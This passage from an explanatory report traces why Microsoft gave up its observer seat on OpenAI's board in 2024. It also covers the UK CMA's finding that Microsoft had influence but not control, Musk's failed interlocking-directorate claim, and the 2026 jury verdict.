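Microsoft gave two connected reasons. It had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, and over the past eight months it had seen "significant progress" and become confident in the company's direction. It therefore no longer believed that its "limited role as an observer" was necessary. (The eight months run from the November announcement; Microsoft had held the right itself for about seven.)

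A week before Microsoft gave up its observer seat, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to give a similar seat to Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive. After Microsoft left, a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told Axios that the company no longer planned to have any observers. Apple never took up the seat, but Axios's account does not establish whether Apple turned it down or OpenAI withdrew the offer.

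In place of observers, OpenAI promised a "new approach to informing and engaging key strategic partners". It named Microsoft and Apple, along with the investors Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies* (Chan, 2024) reported that this meant regular meetings to update them on progress and strengthen collaboration on safety and security. Microsoft kept its contacts with OpenAI's management but could no longer observe board meetings.

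### Did competition authorities drive Microsoft out?

Microsoft did not mention regulators in the parts of the letter that Axios and Chan quoted. The antitrust explanation came from Axios and a competition lawyer, neither of whom cited inside knowledge. Axios pointed out that giving up the seat removed "a potential sticking point" for regulators. The lawyer, Alex Haffner of the British firm Fladgate, told Chan it was "not hard to conclude" that scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision.

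In July 2024, authorities in the UK, the EU and the US were examining different questions about the partnership. The UK inquiry gave Microsoft the clearest reason to give up its observer seat. The CMA was looking at whether Microsoft had increased its control over OpenAI, and board representation is one factor it considers when assessing control. The agency had been collecting evidence since December 2023, although the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) dates the formal launch to March 2025.

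According to a footnote in the CMA's decision, Microsoft sent the CMA a submission on 8 July 2024, the day before its letter giving up the observer seat. The submission argued that OpenAI could and did act independently of Microsoft's interests, citing OpenAI's partnership with Apple as one example. Holding an observer seat weakened that argument, and the CMA later listed the loss of the seat among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. The timing is only circumstantial, but it is the best available evidence that Microsoft gave up the seat because of antitrust concerns.

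The European Commission's position gives that explanation less support. In late June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the Commission would not review the partnership under its merger rules because it had found that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission was instead sending Microsoft further antitrust questions about whether exclusivity terms in the agreements could harm competitors. Microsoft could not change those terms by giving up its observer seat, and it no longer needed to show the Commission that it lacked control.

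The US Federal Trade Commission was also examining the partnership. None of this scrutiny was new. The CMA had invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023, and Bloomberg noted in January that taking the seat could add to regulators' concerns. Microsoft still sent Templeton to the meetings for months.

The planned Apple seat may help explain why Microsoft left when it did. If Schiller had joined, two competing companies would have heard the same confidential discussions. That could have worried competition lawyers, and Microsoft might have disliked it for commercial reasons. No one involved has confirmed this. Microsoft's own explanation is also plausible, since the board had more than doubled in size and Altman was back on it. Scrutiny from regulators probably made the seat easier to give up, since it carried no vote.

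## What regulators and the courts found, 2025 to 2026

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Its decision, published in full that April, contains the most detailed official findings on Microsoft's part in the crisis. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard much of the same story a year later, but it decided only whether Musk had sued in time.

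### Why the crisis prompted a UK inquiry

The CMA had already declined to investigate the 2019 investment because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. After Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements in February 2023, the CMA again declined to act, reasoning that Microsoft had probably been able to influence OpenAI's policy since July 2019 and that the new terms did not change this.

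By the end of 2023, the CMA was too late to challenge the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019. It generally has four months to act from the merger or from when the important facts come to light, whichever is later. It could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control.

Altman's return suggested that Microsoft might have gained more control over OpenAI. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023, citing Microsoft's "potentially important role" in getting him reappointed. It was worried that Microsoft could use greater control to restrict competitors' access to OpenAI's models, particularly in cloud computing and office software.

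### Influence or control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control** is the ability in practice to decide that policy without a majority of votes.
- **A controlling interest** is outright legal control.

The CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. It looks at votes, board representation and commercial dependence, and asks how the relationship works in practice.

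Microsoft conceded during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The concession did Microsoft little harm, because it supported the argument that nothing had changed. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it made a different submission, about Microsoft's position over "five critical inputs" to OpenAI's business, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA redacted the inputs. OpenAI had its own reasons to describe Microsoft as powerful, since it was by then planning a restructuring and told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its rights over the plan to gain more influence.

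The companies' internal documents gave some support to OpenAI's later account. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software developer that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published text does not show whether Microsoft stopped it. The developer apparently built its product on OpenAI's technology without OpenAI's help.

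The documents also weaken one of Microsoft's examples of OpenAI's independence, the partnership with Apple, because OpenAI did not have to defy Microsoft to make it. Apple had approached OpenAI in the first half of 2023, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft "seems to have been content" with a deal.

Better evidence of independence came late in the inquiry. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, including Microsoft, and obtained a large credit facility from banks. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, but OpenAI could get whatever Microsoft didn't supply from other providers and build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

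The CMA relied particularly on these changes when it concluded that Microsoft did not "currently" control OpenAI's commercial policy. That conclusion does not cover how close Microsoft had come to control a year earlier, when OpenAI depended on it more, and outsiders cannot tell because of the redactions.

### The four findings on November 2023

The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the crisis. It made four findings:

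1. The board's decision to dismiss Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and the directors did not consult it.
2. Microsoft had minimal direct communication with the directors afterwards.
3. Microsoft actively supported Altman's return through its job offers, and he might not have got his job back without that support. But OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board, and they organised the petition themselves.
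4. Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

The third finding is the most important. It leaves open the possibility that Microsoft's help was necessary, but does not establish that it was sufficient. This fits the legal test, because a company that can tip a decision others are already fighting for has influence, but control would require the ability to decide the matter itself.

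However, the CMA listed the staff's pressure and Microsoft's support as separate contributions, even though the pressure depended partly on the support. The CMA did not have Toner's 2026 testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff strengthened their threat to leave. That testimony makes Microsoft's influence look greater, although the employees still had to choose to use the offer.

The loss of Microsoft's observer seat was a small part of the CMA's reasoning, alongside the growth of OpenAI's board from four members to ten. (OpenAI had only three directors in December 2023, so the CMA may have counted the observer as the fourth.) The CMA described Microsoft's right to an observer as "relinquished" in one passage and "removed" in another. Microsoft's resignation letter supports the first description, and Microsoft's decision to give up the right is weak evidence that OpenAI could resist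 Microsoft. The larger board is better evidence, since Altman was the only OpenAI executive among the ten members.

The CMA had no jurisdiction to review the partnership under merger law because Microsoft had not moved from influence to control. It therefore did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it stated that its decision was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise".

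### Two people and two boards

In the United States, the observer seat raised a narrower question under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law that bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. Lawyers call this an interlocking directorate. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition, because the law is meant to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate or exchange confidential information.

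Musk added a Section 8 claim to his lawsuit on 14 November 2024. He alleged that Reid Hoffman and Dee Templeton had linked the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI. Hoffman was a director of OpenAI from March 2018 to March 2023 while also sitting on Microsoft's board, and Templeton was Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board.

Hoffman's case was simpler because he had been a full director of both organisations. Templeton was a non-voting observer at OpenAI and an executive, not a director, at Microsoft, so Musk needed a court to accept that an observer could count as a director and that Microsoft had in effect sat on OpenAI's board through her.

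OpenAI replied that the claim was moot because neither person was still affiliated with its board. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disagreed with that reasoning in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission*, filed in court on 10 January 2025. They took no position on the facts but made two legal arguments relevant to Templeton.

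The agencies argued first that an observer "may be a 'director'" in some circumstances, because a company barred from a competitor's boardroom should not be able to get in by sending someone with a different title. They were already enforcing this view. In December 2024, the Chinese technology company Tencent had given up its right to appoint directors or observers at the games company Epic after the Justice Department examined the arrangement.

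They also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a Section 8 claim, because the defendant might create another interlock or still hold sensitive information from the old one. The Star's *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) highlighted the point about retained information. That point was more relevant to Templeton, who had attended meetings for months and would still know what she had heard after leaving the board.

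In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the agencies' filing but would have left out the section arguing that interlocks could count as unfair competition under the FTC Act and, by extension, California law. Joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he wrote that the FTC had no direct interest in the California claim and that the argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law". Neither commissioner objected to the argument about observers.

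The law firm BCLP wrote that the agencies were asking the court to expand the ban on interlocks. What appears to be a version of the same article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, criticized the agencies for citing no case to support their conclusion on resignations.

That criticism goes too far, because the agencies relied on *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 appeals court decision that refused to treat the matter as moot even though a director had resigned and promised to avoid unlawful directorships. But the critics had a point about retained information, where the agencies relied mostly on the law's purpose. The agencies' legal support on observers was also weak. The cases they quoted were about companies placing agents on competitors' boards, and none of the quoted passages dealt with a non-voting observer.

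### Were they competitors?

Section 8 applies only to competitors, and Microsoft's own annual report for the year to June 2024 was some evidence that the two companies competed. It named OpenAI as a competitor in AI and in search and news advertising. Microsoft published the report three weeks after giving up the observer seat.

Even when two companies compete, Section 8 makes an exception if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Microsoft's revenue that year was about $245 billion, so its threshold would have been about $4.9 billion. Its search and news advertising brought in more than $12 billion, so the case might have depended on whether Bing and ChatGPT were competing products, which no court has decided.

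On 17 January 2025, a week after the court filing, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Staff warned that such deals could make it costly for AI developers to change cloud supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The concern about information applied whether or not the investor had a board member or observer. Staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

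### Why the Section 8 claim failed

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers seemed receptive to the claim at first, saying at a February 2025 hearing that she had "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton (Fortune, 2025). A month later she dismissed it in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

The judge based her decision on standing, which requires a plaintiff to have a current or threatened injury when a claim begins. The agencies had discussed mootness, or whether a properly started case has since lost its purpose. She held that a defendant who stops the challenged conduct after being sued may still have to face the case, but that Musk's claim had never properly started, so "there was no claim to moot." Templeton had left four months before Musk made the claim, and Hoffman more than a year and a half before.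 She also found that following *TRW* here would conflict with later Supreme Court decisions.

Musk's side argued that the interlocks might resume, pointing to interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about having left OpenAI's board. The judge did not think this showed a real threat. She also said the plaintiffs had presented "no concrete evidence" that the resignation came only because antitrust regulators were suspicious.

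The order did not decide whether an observer can count as a director, or whether Templeton's role was lawful. But it did show that Microsoft benefited legally from giving up its observer seat when it did. Musk's original complaint, filed on 5 August 2024, did not include a Section 8 claim, and even then such a claim would have come almost a month after Templeton left.

The judge paused the remaining antitrust claims in April 2025 so that the dispute over OpenAI's charitable status could go to trial sooner. That trial did not include the Section 8 claim.

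### The trial and its verdict

Musk mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a for-profit business. He claimed that Microsoft had knowingly helped them breach a charitable trust. When the judge set the trial date, Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* that the trial would probably not include Microsoft. But in January 2026 the judge sent the claim against Microsoft to the jury.

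The judge found "considerable evidence" from which jurors could decide that Microsoft had actual knowledge of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The evidence was strong enough for a trial, but Musk still had to prove his case. She rejected his separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims, and sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm.

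Musk's lawyers used Nadella's conduct in November 2023 to argue that Microsoft had power over the nonprofit itself. The evidence supported influence more strongly than it supported their claim against Microsoft, because helping Altman get his job back or objecting to a director does not establish that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaking a promise to its donors.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. The verdict form covered only the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out, so the jury made no finding on whether anyone had breached a trust or whether Microsoft had helped. Tolomia (2026) wrote that Microsoft and the other defendants had been "cleared of all claims", which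 is accurate only in the sense that they were cleared of liability.

The crisis probably had little effect on the result. Musk first sued in this case less than nine months after Altman's dismissal and added Microsoft as a defendant within a year of it. If his claims were already too old, the jurors must have traced them to earlier events.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the jury had decided a question of fact (when the time limit ran out) and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer.

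On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and any others that had not reached final judgment (MLex, 2026). Later that month Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead to the court considering the antitrust claims. They doubted that the claims would succeed, given the judge's scepticism. After the trial, she had said that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

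In a separate case, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to buy computing power only from Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Microsoft's stake since October 2025

When the CMA made its decision, it did not know how large a stake Microsoft would get in a restructured OpenAI or what rights would come with it. The companies settled this on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and Microsoft received about 27% of it, a stake Microsoft valued at about $135 billion. Any shares OpenAI has issued since then will have reduced that percentage, unless Microsoft bought enough of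 them to maintain it.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. The new terms also gave Microsoft some protection against OpenAI's board. An independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

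The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The terms Microsoft announced did not include a board seat or an observer.
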